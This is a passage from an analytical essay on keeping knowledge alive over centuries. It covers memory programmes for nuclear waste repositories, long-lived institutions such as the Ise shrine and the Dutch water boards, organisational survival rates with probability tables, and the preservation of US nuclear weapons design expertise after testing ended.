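The marker panels and the atomic priesthood treated later generations mainly as potential intruders. The initiative instead set out to help them make informed decisions, including a decision to open the repository. One participant called it "ludicrous" to think that people today should dictate what people do several hundred years from now. Later societies may have better ways of treating the waste or find a use for it.

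There are also practical reasons to explain the danger. Hiding a site does not stop people from digging there, as Hanford showed, and a strong warning without an explanation can make them curious. Readers will also ignore a warning if they take it for an outdated superstition. If they know what is in the ground and how it could hurt them, they can judge new situations that the warning's writers never thought of.

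Some people in the industry would still prefer that everyone forgot the repositories. Petri Paju, a historian at the University of Turku, interviewed Finnish experts, who stressed that the country's repository was designed to be safe without human help. They worried that distorted memories could make a marker dangerous. Stephan Hotzel, who chaired the initiative in its later years, argued against forgetting at a workshop whose proceedings appear in NEA's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025). He said that nobody can order a society to forget and that forgetting would not prevent accidental drilling.

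Hotzel is right that forgetting cannot be planned. But Hanford is weak evidence against the Finnish view, because its waste lay close to the surface on a site where people were bound to dig again. People would have far less reason to dig down to a repository hundreds of metres deep in common rock, with nothing valuable nearby. The better argument for informing people is that the same information can prevent accidental intrusion and help anyone who decides to go in deliberately.

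### From author to reader

The initiative divided the handover into three jobs, for an author, a curator and a reader. The Centre de la Manche, which took waste from 1969 to 1994, is a useful example because it has already stopped taking it.

The authors are the people who built and filled the site. They have to decide what is worth keeping, collect it from offices and contractors, and write down what they all know but have never needed to say, such as why a measurement was taken at one place and not another. French rules require the operator to provide a first version of a short "summary memory file" when the site enters its closure phase, and a "detailed memory file" when it enters the period of surveillance after closure. If the authors wait longer, the colleagues who know the answers may have retired. The Hungarian failure began at this stage, but nobody noticed until the licence came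 up for renewal.

The curators keep the material usable after its authors have left. Andra, the French waste agency, favours permanent paper, which it expects to last 600 to 1,000 years. It also supported the development of a sapphire disk that could hold large numbers of engraved pages for perhaps a million years. The disk raised questions about which languages to use, what pictures to include, and whether anyone should be able to update it. The curators' work also has to continue through reorganisations. The NEA found that the risk of loss is especially high when a project ends and another body takes over. National rules hardly cover who will be responsible for a repository in the longer term.

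The reader has the hardest job and cannot ask the author questions. Suppose a construction company wants to dig near the site in 200 years. Someone there must first suspect that there is something to look up, perhaps because of a restriction in the land register or a local story. The summary file explains the danger and points to the detailed file. But an engineer needs to know enough about radiation, groundwater and old concrete to use the detailed file, and that training has to come from elsewhere in society.

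This is why the initiative recommended a "dual-track strategy", an idea that appears in a Nordic study of 1993. The strategy combines mediated transmission, through archives, schools and successive custodians, with direct transmission, through markers and time capsules, in case the chain breaks. The tracks also support each other. Some of Japan's "tsunami stones", which warn people not to build below a certain height, have lasted for a very long time, but the agency's study found that they worked only where people also held commemorations, taught the warning in schools and respected their ancestors. This evidence comes from a handful of coastal communities facing a danger that returns every few generations, whereas a successful repository would give people no such reminders.

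### Seal it or look after it

All of this assumes that the waste will eventually be sealed underground. Others have argued that sealing it is a mistake, because people could no longer reach it to make repairs and might not notice a leak.

The Nuclear Guardianship movement grew up in California around 1990, led by Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism and an environmental activist. Its members wanted the production of nuclear waste to stop. They wanted existing waste kept where people could inspect it and repair the containers, and moved only as a last resort. They thought communities could keep watch over it for a very long time by drawing on moral and religious traditions. Unlike Sebeok's secretive priesthood, the guardians were to teach the public everything they knew.

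In Canada, the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility and its president, the mathematician Gordon Edwards, have promoted a more administrative version called rolling stewardship. Custodians would store the waste where they could monitor and retrieve it, and would repackage it as containers aged, until somebody found a way to make it harmless. About every 20 years, at a formal changing of the guard, one group would teach the next what the waste was and how to handle it. Canada's official plan is still a deep repository, though it includes a long period of monitoring before final closure. The country's Nuclear Waste Management Organization chose a site in northwestern Ontario in 2024.

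Rolling stewardship helps preserve knowledge because people who have to inspect and repackage waste keep learning how to do it, whereas nobody has to practise these skills at a sealed repository. A mistake in the handover is also likely to show up while someone who can correct it is still alive.

Its critics reply that it leaves the work, the cost and some of the radiation exposure to people who never benefited from the electricity. It also depends on every future society being stable, wealthy and interested enough to continue. A war or a long depression could leave the waste in ageing containers near the surface with nobody in charge. Preserving the memory of a sealed site is a much smaller burden. Hotzel accepted that later generations cannot be spared every burden, since they will have to live with the waste anyway, and said the aim should be to avoid an undue one. Belgium is trying to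 pay for part of the burden in advance. The communities that host its surface site for short-lived waste have a local fund for projects that benefit the area and keep the memory of the site alive, and the intention is to spend only the interest if possible.

The case for relying on continued care depends heavily on how long the waste stays dangerous. With a handover every 20 years, 300 years of care takes 15 handovers and 10,000 years takes 500. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 86% over 300 years and less than 1% over 10,000. Even at 99.9% each, the chance over 10,000 years would be only 61%. After a failed handover, later people might find the waste and learn to manage it again, but it could harm them first. On these figures, care looks reasonable for short-lived waste such as Belgium's, which has to be watched for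 about 300 years, but a poor choice for plutonium. The NEA's surveys also support caution, since the organisations in them lost important information within decades.

American regulators wrote a similar judgement into law. In its 1985 standard for long-lived waste, the Environmental Protection Agency required operators to keep up active institutional control, such as guarding and maintenance, for as long as practicable. But when operators calculate whether a repository will contain its waste for 10,000 years, they may not count on that control after the first 100, so they must assume that no guard will stop a drilling crew after that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same 100-year limit to sites for low-level waste.

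The rule is a safety margin, not a forecast. The agency had not shown that institutions fail after a century, and operators may go on guarding a site for much longer. The rule stops them from making up for a poor site or weak barriers by promising that somebody will always be there. The standard does let an operator ask for some credit for passive controls, such as markers and archives. The Department of Energy asked for this credit at the New Mexico plant, but the Environmental Protection Agency refused it when it certified the site in 1998. The plant therefore had to meet the standard on the assumption that its elaborate markers would deter nobody.

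In all 12 countries that the Nuclear Energy Agency studied, an operator has to show that a repository will be safe even if everyone forgets it. This requirement protects the public but weakens the incentive to preserve knowledge, because an operator can meet it without doing so.

### What programmes do now

The longest-running practical example is the US Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management, created in 2003 to look after contaminated sites from the Second World War and the Cold War once the main clean-up is over. It had 101 sites in 2022. The office monitors them, maintains markers, and keeps central and local archives. It also runs groundwater treatment systems at some sites, which gives its staff a reason to stay competent. Farmers can graze animals or cut hay on some of the land free of charge, and in return they watch the sites and report to the office.

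The office also tests whether its restrictions would hold. Staff have submitted a fake application for a permit to drill a well where wells are banned. This is one of the few real experiments in the field. It shows whether the official handling the application would notice the ban today, and the office can repeat it whenever the officials or their computer systems change.

Brian Zimmerman, who manages the Fernald site in Ohio, described it at the 2022 workshop. A factory there secretly made uranium metal for weapons from 1951 to 1989, and by the 1980s the contamination was obvious. A citizens' board helped plan the clean-up and agreed to leave 85% of the contaminated soil and debris on the site in a purpose-built disposal area. The land opened as a nature park in 2008, with 11 kilometres of trails and a visitor centre about the site's history. Staff publish environmental data every year and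 go through them with residents at a public meeting, and some of the site's harshest critics have become its strongest supporters. But the site has been a park for less than two decades, and many of the people who fought over the clean-up still remember it.

France has the most developed programme of the countries that presented their plans at the workshop. It requires the two memory files, and groups of residents near the sites discuss how to pass the memory on. Andra has also paid artists to work on the subject, one of whom set out in 2022 to create a myth about the origin of radioactive waste and tell it through shadow theatre. The archives and local groups are already operating, but it is uncertain whether the art will help anyone remember.

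Sweden requires the operator of a repository to identify and preserve technical and social information, keep it up to date until closure, and hold it in archives in at least two separate places. The operator also needs an action plan for this work. The regulator was revising these rules in 2022, and how responsibility would pass to the state was still under discussion. Swiss law requires a permanent marker, but the first concept for one is expected only when the operator applies for a construction licence, probably in the 2040s.

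Finland is the most striking case because its repository project is so far ahead. Posiva, the company building the repository, applied for an operating licence in December 2021. It covered markers and the preservation of knowledge in a working report separate from the application. Sami Naumer of VTT, a state-owned research centre, told the workshop that the country's plans for preserving information existed only on paper. The rules assigned responsibility for technical data but did not address the wider questions of knowledge and memory. Nobody had decided how long the protective zones around the repositories should last. Most of the experts Paju interviewed thought the subject mattered but could wait, since closure is not due until about 2100. The NEA's surveys suggest that waiting is a mistake, because much of what a later reader will need is in the heads of people now working on the project.

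An NEA expert group on awareness preservation organised the 2022 workshop. The NEA published the proceedings in 2025, but they describe national programmes as they stood in 2022. The group has since become the Expert Group on Archiving and Awareness Preservation. At a symposium in Yokohama in October 2025, according to NEA's *Building holistic information, data and knowledge management for radioactive waste*, Magwood called for more effort to preserve knowledge, partly because many countries are again planning new reactors.

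The main claim behind these programmes is that people will still understand a deep repository long after it closes. Nobody can test this yet, because no country has closed a deep repository for spent fuel. In June 2026 about 20 members of the expert group spent a day discussing what different futures might mean for the key information file. *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste* (Holtorf, 2026) reports that one of them thought a file designed today would be "entirely meaningless" by the time a repository closes, at least a century from now. He said the file mattered for what people learned by designing it. If he is right, a programme should have each new generation of staff write the file again from the underlying records, and treat any part they cannot explain as an early sign that knowledge is being lost.

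## Institutions that have lasted for centuries

Radioactive waste programmes are only a few decades old, so evidence about longer periods has to come from older institutions. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted only about 85 institutions in the Western world that dated from before 1520 and still had a recognizable form, similar functions and an unbroken history. Some 70 of them were universities. The others included the Catholic Church, several Swiss cantons and the parliaments of Britain, Iceland and the Isle of Man. Iceland's parliament does not strictly qualify, because the Danish king abolished it in 1800 and it did not meet again until 1845.

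An organisation can keep its name and ceremonies after its members have lost a skill, so its age does not show that they still understand what its founders understood. A craft can also survive after the organisation that funded it has ceased to exist.

### The Ise shrine

Ise Jingu, in central Japan, is the country's most revered Shinto shrine. About every 20 years, carpenters build copies of its main wooden buildings on empty plots beside the old ones. Priests move the deities across, and workers take the old buildings down. Craftspeople also remake more than 1,500 garments and other ritual objects. According to the Associated Press (2025), the current rebuilding began in 2025, will end in 2033 and will cost about $390 million. Wong's *Evolving to Stay the Same* lists the two main shrines, 14 auxiliary shrines and the entrance bridge as the structures that are rebuilt. The Associated Press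 reports that workers will replace all 125 shrine buildings, but 125 is the number of shrines in the whole complex.

The 20-year interval suits a working life. A carpenter who is 25 at one rebuilding will be 45 at the next, when he can lead the work and teach. He would be 65 if Ise skipped one rebuilding and 85 if it skipped two. Tokyo Journal's *Reflections on Time at the Grand Shrines of Ise* describes a group of more than a hundred carpenters, the youngest in their thirties or forties. These men had worked on the shrines once, and their fathers and grandfathers had done so once or twice.

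Ise gives carpenters a large and exacting job at a predictable date, and work for other customers keeps their skills in use between rebuildings. Kawai Takami, whom the Kyoto Journal interviewed, took part in the 2013 rebuilding but spends most of his time on other traditional buildings and on teaching younger craftsmen. The timber needs longer planning, and *Ise Jingu (long version)*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes a 200-year planting project that the shrine began in the early twentieth century to grow all its own cypress.

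The rebuilding of the Ise shrines stopped for more than a century, although popular accounts often claim that it has continued every two decades for 1,300 years. Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shinto in the Early Modern Period (1)* dates the last rebuildings before the break to 1434 for the Outer Shrine and 1462 for the Inner Shrine, and the next ones to 1563 and 1585. By then, nobody who had worked on the earlier buildings was alive to teach the new builders.

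In the early centuries, the chief priest of Ise Shrine paid for its rebuilding from shrine taxes, and a law later moved the cost to public funds, according to the Encyclopedia of Shinto. Samurai Archives' *Ise Shrine* attributes a break in the rebuilding to the imperial court's inability to pay during a long period of civil war. Two Buddhist nuns raised the money to start again, and three successive warlords contributed. From 1669 the shrine's own priests took over the fundraising because they thought it improper for Buddhists to lead it. The state took control of the shrines in the late nineteenth century and gave them up after the Second World War. Private donors now matter a great deal, and a former president of Toyota has headed the worshippers' association.

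The organisation changed in other ways too. Writers in Kyoto's *Teeuwen on Ise Jingu* reports a talk by the historian Mark Teeuwen, who divides Ise's history into six periods with different values and business models. The shrine was once the seat of the lord of the underworld and sold indulgences. In the late nineteenth century the government replaced its hereditary priests with appointees and rearranged the buildings.

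Ise is therefore good evidence that a craft can survive changes of owner, staff and doctrine, but weaker evidence that people can copy a building exactly for 1,300 years. The builders of 1563 and 1585 were probably able to rebuild the shrines because carpenters elsewhere had continued to build shrines and temples, and because written registers from the year 804 gave dimensions. It is uncertain how closely the new buildings matched the older ones. Officials who revived court rituals that had lapsed in the same wars could not restore all of them to their original form after so long, which gives some reason to doubt that the match was exact.

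### The Dutch water boards

The Dutch water boards are a harder test of technical understanding, because a badly kept dike can fail in a flood. Farmers and landowners began forming them in the Middle Ages to drain land and hold back water. The board for Rijnland, the area around Leiden, dates to at least 1255 and still exists. The country had about 3,500 boards in 1850, and mergers have since reduced them to 21.

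At first each landholder had to maintain a stretch of dike. The board inspected it, fined him for poor work and could take his land if he failed to do his share. Taxes gradually replaced this labour. The boards now have elected councils and fund most of their work with their own taxes on residents, landowners and businesses. The national government helps pay to strengthen the main flood defences, but the boards do not depend on its budget to keep the pumps running.

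Surveyors and dike masters used to learn mainly on the job. Since a national engineering school opened at Delft in 1842, the water boards have been able to hire people trained elsewhere. Staff use their skills constantly, because much of the western Netherlands lies below sea level and would flood without pumping. They inspect the dikes regularly, and volunteers in "dike armies" rehearse patrols for high water.

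The boards have still failed badly. In 1421, after civil war had disrupted maintenance, a storm flooded the Grote Waard, a large area of farmland near Dordrecht. People took centuries to reclaim much of it, and one part, the Biesbosch, is still a wetland. In February 1953 the sea broke through in the southwest and killed 1,836 people. Johan van Veen, an engineer in the national water service, had warned for years that the dikes there were too low, but many of the small boards responsible for them had little money. The government then built the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers, and pressed the boards to merge. The boards survived the disaster partly because a national body had the engineers and money to rebuild.

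Success has also made the danger less visible to everyone else. The OECD's *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (2014) found an "awareness gap" among Dutch people, who took their protection for granted. In August 2003 a canal dike at Wilnis, near Utrecht, slid out of place during a drought because its peat had dried and become too light to hold back the water. Constant work had kept engineers competent at watching dikes when the water was high, but it had given them little preparation for this rarer kind of failure.

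### Universities and monasteries

Universities have survived for centuries while the subjects they teach have changed. Their funding has changed too. Medieval universities drew their income from students' fees, church posts and endowments, and most European universities now depend heavily on the state. Medieval universities were built around training new teachers, since a degree was at first a licence to teach, and the existing teachers practised teaching every term.

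What universities taught changed almost completely. A medical student in 1400 studied Galen and Avicenna, whose accounts of the body no medical school now teaches as true. This is an encouraging precedent for a technology that keeps changing, because the universities replaced the content and kept the ability to train people, though it would count as a failure for anyone trying to preserve Galen's medicine. The change could be slow, and some professors defended Galen's anatomy for decades after Andreas Vesalius published his corrections in 1543.

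Benedictine monasteries supported themselves mainly from land and their own work, and trained newcomers through a probationary period and daily life in the community. Monks sang plainchant several times a day, but it still changed over the centuries. The earliest notation showed roughly how a melody rose and fell, as a reminder to singers who already knew it. Later singers altered the rhythm, and editors in Rome published heavily revised melodies in 1614 and 1615. In the nineteenth century, monks at Solesmes in France began comparing medieval manuscripts to recover the older versions. They restored many of the melodies, but scholars still disagree about the rhythm.

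The monks had custodians, daily practice and written records, but for centuries nobody systematically compared their singing with an earlier standard, and a wrong rhythm did no visible harm. Practice kept them able to sing but did not ensure that they sang what their predecessors had sung. With a dike, water exposes mistakes, but only the kinds that cause failures often enough for people to learn from them.

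### Institutional constancy

*Assuring Institutional Constancy* (1996), by the Berkeley political scientist Todd La Porte and Ann Keller, sets out the conditions an organisation would need to meet to look after a hazard for many generations. They called this quality institutional constancy. The preface to La Porte's later report, *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (1998), quotes his definition of it as "faithful adherence to an organization's mission and its operational imperatives" while the institutions around the organisation change.

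Half of the conditions concern commitment:

- The organisation has a formal goal of keeping to the original agreement.
- Leaders of high standing repeat that commitment to the staff.
- Norms within the organisation support promises that last for many generations.
- Regulators and public groups outside it apply pressure.

The rest concern capacity:

- The organisation has the administrative and technical means to do the work, and rewards people for doing it.
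- It has enough money to pass technical and institutional knowledge from each generation of workers and managers to the next.
- Analysts study how present decisions will affect people in the distant future.
- Staff can detect the early signs of a failure and correct it.

The historical cases fit these conditions fairly well. Fifteenth-century Ise had the goal and the norms but no money. The monasteries were committed but had poor means of detecting change. In the Dutch southwest before 1953, an engineer detected the problem but the boards lacked the resources to correct it.

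But La Porte and Keller's list is a reasoned proposal without a measured success rate, because they did not derive it by comparing organisations that had lasted with similar ones that had not. La Porte spent about a year, on and off, studying the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and interviewed more than 110 people in and around the laboratory. He concluded that anyone designing such an institution had only "the slimmest of analytical bases" to work from.

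### Planning for failure

The reliability of such institutions was a practical question for the U.S. Department of Energy, which expected that 109 of its 144 waste sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It planned to rely on fences, legal restrictions, monitoring and maintenance for as long as the hazards lasted, and its officials regarded this as cheap. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) found no convincing evidence that such measures are reliable over the long term. It advised planners to plan on the assumption that many of the barriers and stewardship measures would eventually fail.

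One of several reasons the committee gave is the "atrophy of vigilance", in which a long run without accidents makes people complacent and makes safety work look like a good place to cut spending. More than 8,000 tankers had used the oil port at Valdez, Alaska, without a catastrophe before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. By then the Coast Guard had cut back its radar to save money, and the staff on duty were not bothering to watch what remained. The committee found cases in which vigilance had declined within a decade.

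Another reason is that an organisation's mission can change, either officially or because managers reward other work. Governments can also withdraw what they have promised. Congress passed a carefully negotiated law on nuclear waste in 1982 and made at least two major changes to it within ten years, both at the last minute and with little debate. It also moved the clean-up of a group of old sites from the Department of Energy to the Army Corps of Engineers. The department was to get each site back two years after its clean-up and look after any that were still contaminated, although it had little say in how the Corps cleaned them.

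Some of the committee's remedies resemble practices at Ise and in the Netherlands. It suggested trust funds to protect the work from annual budget cuts. It wanted more than one organisation to be responsible for the same task, and the public to be able to see and question decisions. It also suggested rewarding people who detect lapses, and creating new institutions for at least part of the future stewardship, because agencies that are good at one mission often adapt badly to another. It warned against depending on citizens' groups, since they lose vigilance too.

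La Porte and Keller ask what would make an institution last, while the National Research Council asks how far anyone should rely on it lasting. Their answers are compatible, and the council's report cites La Porte and Keller's argument that managing nuclear waste needs more constancy than the usual "muddling through" can provide. Both want secure funding, rewards for routine work, outside scrutiny and early detection of failure. Neither assumes that an agency will normally survive for long just because it has a mandate.

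They differ more in how much they emphasise change. Constancy means holding to a mission, whereas the committee wanted managers to keep reopening their decisions as they learned more. It acknowledged that stability can reduce flexibility. It also doubted that the reviews would be done well, given the Environmental Protection Agency's record with the five-year reviews the law already required. Judging by the universities, one way to combine the two aims is to keep the duty to train people constant and let the content change.

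The report is a limited guide to preserving expertise. In the dispute over perpetual care of waste, the committee could recommend removing contamination where possible, so that a later lapse would matter less. It thought stewardship might be an acceptable alternative for tens to a few hundred years, but perhaps not for many thousands. A society that uses a technology every day cannot remove its need for experts in this way, but it can prepare to recover from a lapse. *Radioactive Waste Management and Constructing Memory for Future Generations* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2015) likewise advises planning for a loss of oversight at repositories and preserving what would help a later society resume it.

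### How long organisations last

Ise, Rijnland and the old universities are well known because they lasted. A study of survivors alone would find that they had rituals, taxes or endowments, but institutions that disappeared may have had them too. Avoiding this survivorship bias requires starting with a complete group of institutions and counting how many survive.

Researchers have measured how long several kinds of organisation last. Daepp and colleagues' *The Mortality of Companies* (2015) found that, among more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies, about half of those of any given age disappeared within roughly the next ten and a half years. Many were taken over, and their staff may have continued to do the same work. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found a mean duration of about 220 years among 41 ancient empires. Rost and colleagues' *The Corporate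 Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2010) found an average life of almost 500 years for 134 abbeys in southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland, including abbeys that had closed.

Estimates of how many government agencies survive depend on how researchers count them. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. This method misses any agency that opened and closed between those dates. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed agencies from their creation and found that 62% of those founded since 1946 had closed by 1997. Kaufman's figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a new agency will last.

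The table below converts four of these findings into a yearly risk and extends it forward, assuming that the risk never changes.

| Kind of organisation | Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded companies | 6.4% | 0.1% | Close to zero |
| Ancient empires | 0.45% | 63% | 26% |
| US agencies already existing in 1923 | 0.33% | 72% | 37% |
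| Benedictine abbeys | 0.2% | 82% | 55% |

The assumption of constant risk is rough. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer et al., 2023) found that the risk to premodern states rose over their first two centuries. The figures also measure how long organisations last, and the understanding inside them may last for a shorter or longer time. Even so, the differences are large enough to make a company, including any of the leading AI developers, a poor place to keep the only copy of an important skill.

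### Several bodies and shared causes of failure

The obvious protection is to have more than one institution. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing every year, which is worse than the abbeys' record and much better than the companies'. A single institution then has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years (0.99^100) and a 5% chance of lasting 300. With five institutions that fail independently, the chance that at least one remains is about 90% after 100 years (1 − 0.63^5) and 22% after 300.

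The assumption that institutions fail independently is hard to satisfy, because one war, law or economic crisis can close many of them at once. Europe had 143 universities in 1789 and only 83 in 1815, according to the historian Walter Rüegg. If 1% had closed each year, about 110 would have survived. Revolutionary France abolished all its universities, and the Napoleonic wars and reforms closed many elsewhere. The abbeys of Bavaria had their own lands and leaders, but the state dissolved nearly all of them in 1803. The two main shrines at Ise stopped being rebuilt within a few decades of each other because they depended on the same impoverished court.

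Suppose half of the 1% annual risk comes from events that would destroy all five bodies together, and half from problems that affect only one. The chance of going 100 years without a shared disaster is then 61%. Without such a disaster, at least one body would almost certainly survive its own problems, so the chance that at least one lasts the century is about 60%, instead of the 90% expected if all the risks were independent. Adding more bodies hardly helps, because even a thousand could not raise the figure above 61%.

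Replacing the bodies that fail makes a much bigger difference. In the last two rows of the table below, the survivors restore the number of bodies to five every 25 years, for example by sending out teachers.

| Arrangement | At least one after 100 years | At least one after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 37% | 5% |
| Five, independent | 90% | 22% |
| Five, half of the risk shared | 60% | 16% |
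| Five, all of the risk shared | 37% | 5% |
| Five, independent, with replacement | 99.8% | 99% |
| Five, half of the risk shared, with replacement | 61% | 22% |

If the risks are independent, replacing failed bodies raises the group's chance of lasting 300 years from 22% to 99%. All five are very unlikely to fail within the same 25 years, and each restoration returns the group to full strength. This depends on somebody noticing the loss and paying to repair it, and on the survivors still being competent to teach. Replacement does little about shared disasters, which still limit the chance over 300 years to 22%.

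That limit applies only if a shared failure is permanent, and failed institutions can sometimes be revived. Rebuilding at Ise resumed after a gap of more than 120 years, when new patrons could hire carpenters who had learned on other buildings. The French Revolution closed the monastery at Solesmes, but a group of priests started monastic life there again in 1833 with the help of old books and the example of other communities. In both cases, some of what people needed had survived outside the institution that failed. Five centres for the same expertise would therefore be safer if they had different funders, were in different countries, and had former staff and pupils working in related trades.

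## Nuclear weapons design after the end of testing

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. Until then, weapon designers had learned their trade through testing, and senior designers had used tests to judge them. Because the country kept its weapons, its laboratories have spent more than three decades trying to preserve that expertise without testing. This is probably the longest deliberate attempt of its kind. Someone who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026, and few of the designers who took part in a test are still working.

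Many of the people responsible for the weapons thought it unwise to stop testing them. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to argue for more tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, she also invited three physicists who wanted a test ban, which dismayed the directors, and watched the two sides debate for two days. President Clinton extended the moratorium that summer. Congress then passed a law ordering the Department of Energy to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests, which led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program.

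### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented. Most people assume this is impossible because the science is in print. In their view, however, designers also need tacit knowledge, which newcomers can get only by working with people who have it or by repeating the trial and error that created it. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the people with this knowledge would die or retire without successors. A country that wanted the weapons again would still have the documents, but it would have to reinvent much of what it once knew. This could happen even if no government intended it.

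The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty people, most of them current or retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives. They asked only about unclassified matters. By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but did not trust them alone. Every program was an approximation that they had to adjust against test results, and they thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy a test released. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Deciding when to believe a program took judgement, which one designer tried and failed to set down in a classified textbook.

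New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They worked beside senior colleagues and submitted their ideas for review, which could be brutal. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

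The factories also needed the designers' judgement. When workers found a nick or scratch on a part, they reported it to a laboratory, where a designer decided whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. According to one account, the paperwork had never been exact enough for anyone to reproduce a weapon from it, and individual workers learned how to supply what was missing.

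These witnesses had a reason to exaggerate the value of their judgement, since it was an argument against a test ban that many of them opposed. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but argued that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs.

### What repeating the work cost

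The other evidence was historical. In 1942 the future director of Los Alamos thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Later programmes began with the knowledge that the task was possible, and some had detailed information about how the Americans had done it, but none finished faster.

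| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Contact with members of an earlier team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The team's leader had to justify asking for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 it planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, excluding industrial workers, with over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

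The durations in the table are weak evidence on their own. If personal contact were decisive, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union, but Britain had less money, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and nobody can separate the time that took from the time spent on design.

Livermore is a clearer case, because it could draw on the national stock of material. When it opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet it had no successful test until March 1955. Here too there is another explanation, since Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The first test in every foreign programme seems to have worked, which also counts against the strongest version of the thesis.

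Iraq's programme is better evidence on whether a country can make up for a lack of expertise by buying technology. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly, bought advanced equipment from Western companies and obtained relevant computer programs. In 1991, after some fifteen years, it still had no weapon. An Israeli air raid had set the programme back in 1981, but its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

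MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that a lost capability could be reinvented, because people who know that a task is possible will persist with it and the civilian nuclear industry keeps related skills in use. They could not rule out a crude weapon that needed much less judgement than a modern one. But they expected reinvention after a long gap to take considerable effort, even for a country with full records, and that effort would give inspectors a better chance of noticing.

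Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the institutions and materials that support the weapons. Others see this erosion as a danger, because some strategists hope that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter each other by being able to rebuild them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the analyst Christopher Ford's warning that a former nuclear power might find its old skills "terribly hard to re-learn".

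### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had come close to testing the thesis directly thirty years earlier. In 1964 American officials wanted to know how easily another country could join the four that already had nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the laboratory recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and who had to produce a credible design from public sources. They started in a university library and worked part-time for three years.

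When the three physicists wanted to run a test, they wrote a description of it and gave it to an intermediary. Weapons designers whose names they never learned worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists submitted their final design in 1967. After they had lectured about it at several government agencies, a Livermore designer told them that it would have worked, with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

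Nautilus concludes that the obstacle to making a bomb was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. The experiment shows that capable physicists can get from published science to a plausible design without an apprenticeship in weapons. But the participants never had to build anything, so they avoided the practical engineering that had caused most of the trouble in the national programmes. They also had experienced designers to tell them how a test would turn out whenever they needed to know, which a real newcomer would lack. Those answers must have contained some of the judgement that the experiment was meant to exclude.

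The result therefore weakens the popular idea of a bomb secret more than the claim about tacit knowledge. The three physicists also needed only a design that would explode, whereas American designers now have to decide whether a particular old and highly refined weapon will still perform as intended after its parts have aged and factories have replaced some of them.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has revised the thesis in another way. In a 2012 article, he and Christopher Henke described the end of testing as damaging the credibility of weapons knowledge, which the laboratories then worked to repair. On this view, what counts as competent judgement depends on individual designers' skill and also on institutions, instruments and routines, which people can rebuild around a new kind of work. This helps explain why the laboratories kept their authority when testing stopped. It doesn't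 show whether they kept all of their ability, since an institution can repair its credibility without recovering a lost skill.

### What replaced the tests

Stockpile stewardship changed weapons scientists' work as well as their training. During the Cold War, laboratories replaced each type of weapon with a newer one before it grew old. Now they have to maintain old ones. Foreign Policy In Focus discusses the work of the anthropologist Joseph Masco, who says that weapons scientists have become gerontologists. He quotes a member of the programme as saying that the laboratories knew how to design new weapons but not how to certify old ones as they aged.

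Computer simulation has replaced much of nuclear testing. Even before testing ended, designers had a rule that nobody used a new program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, and designers use the archived measurements to check both the program and the person using it. A trainee can study why an old prediction was wrong and try to make a better one.

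The laboratories run experiments whose results nobody knows in advance. They use powerful lasers and X-ray machines, and they conduct underground experiments in Nevada that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A young designer can predict the result, wait for it and then explain to colleagues why the prediction was wrong. This preserves the most valuable part of the old apprenticeship, but each experiment covers only part of what a full test covered.

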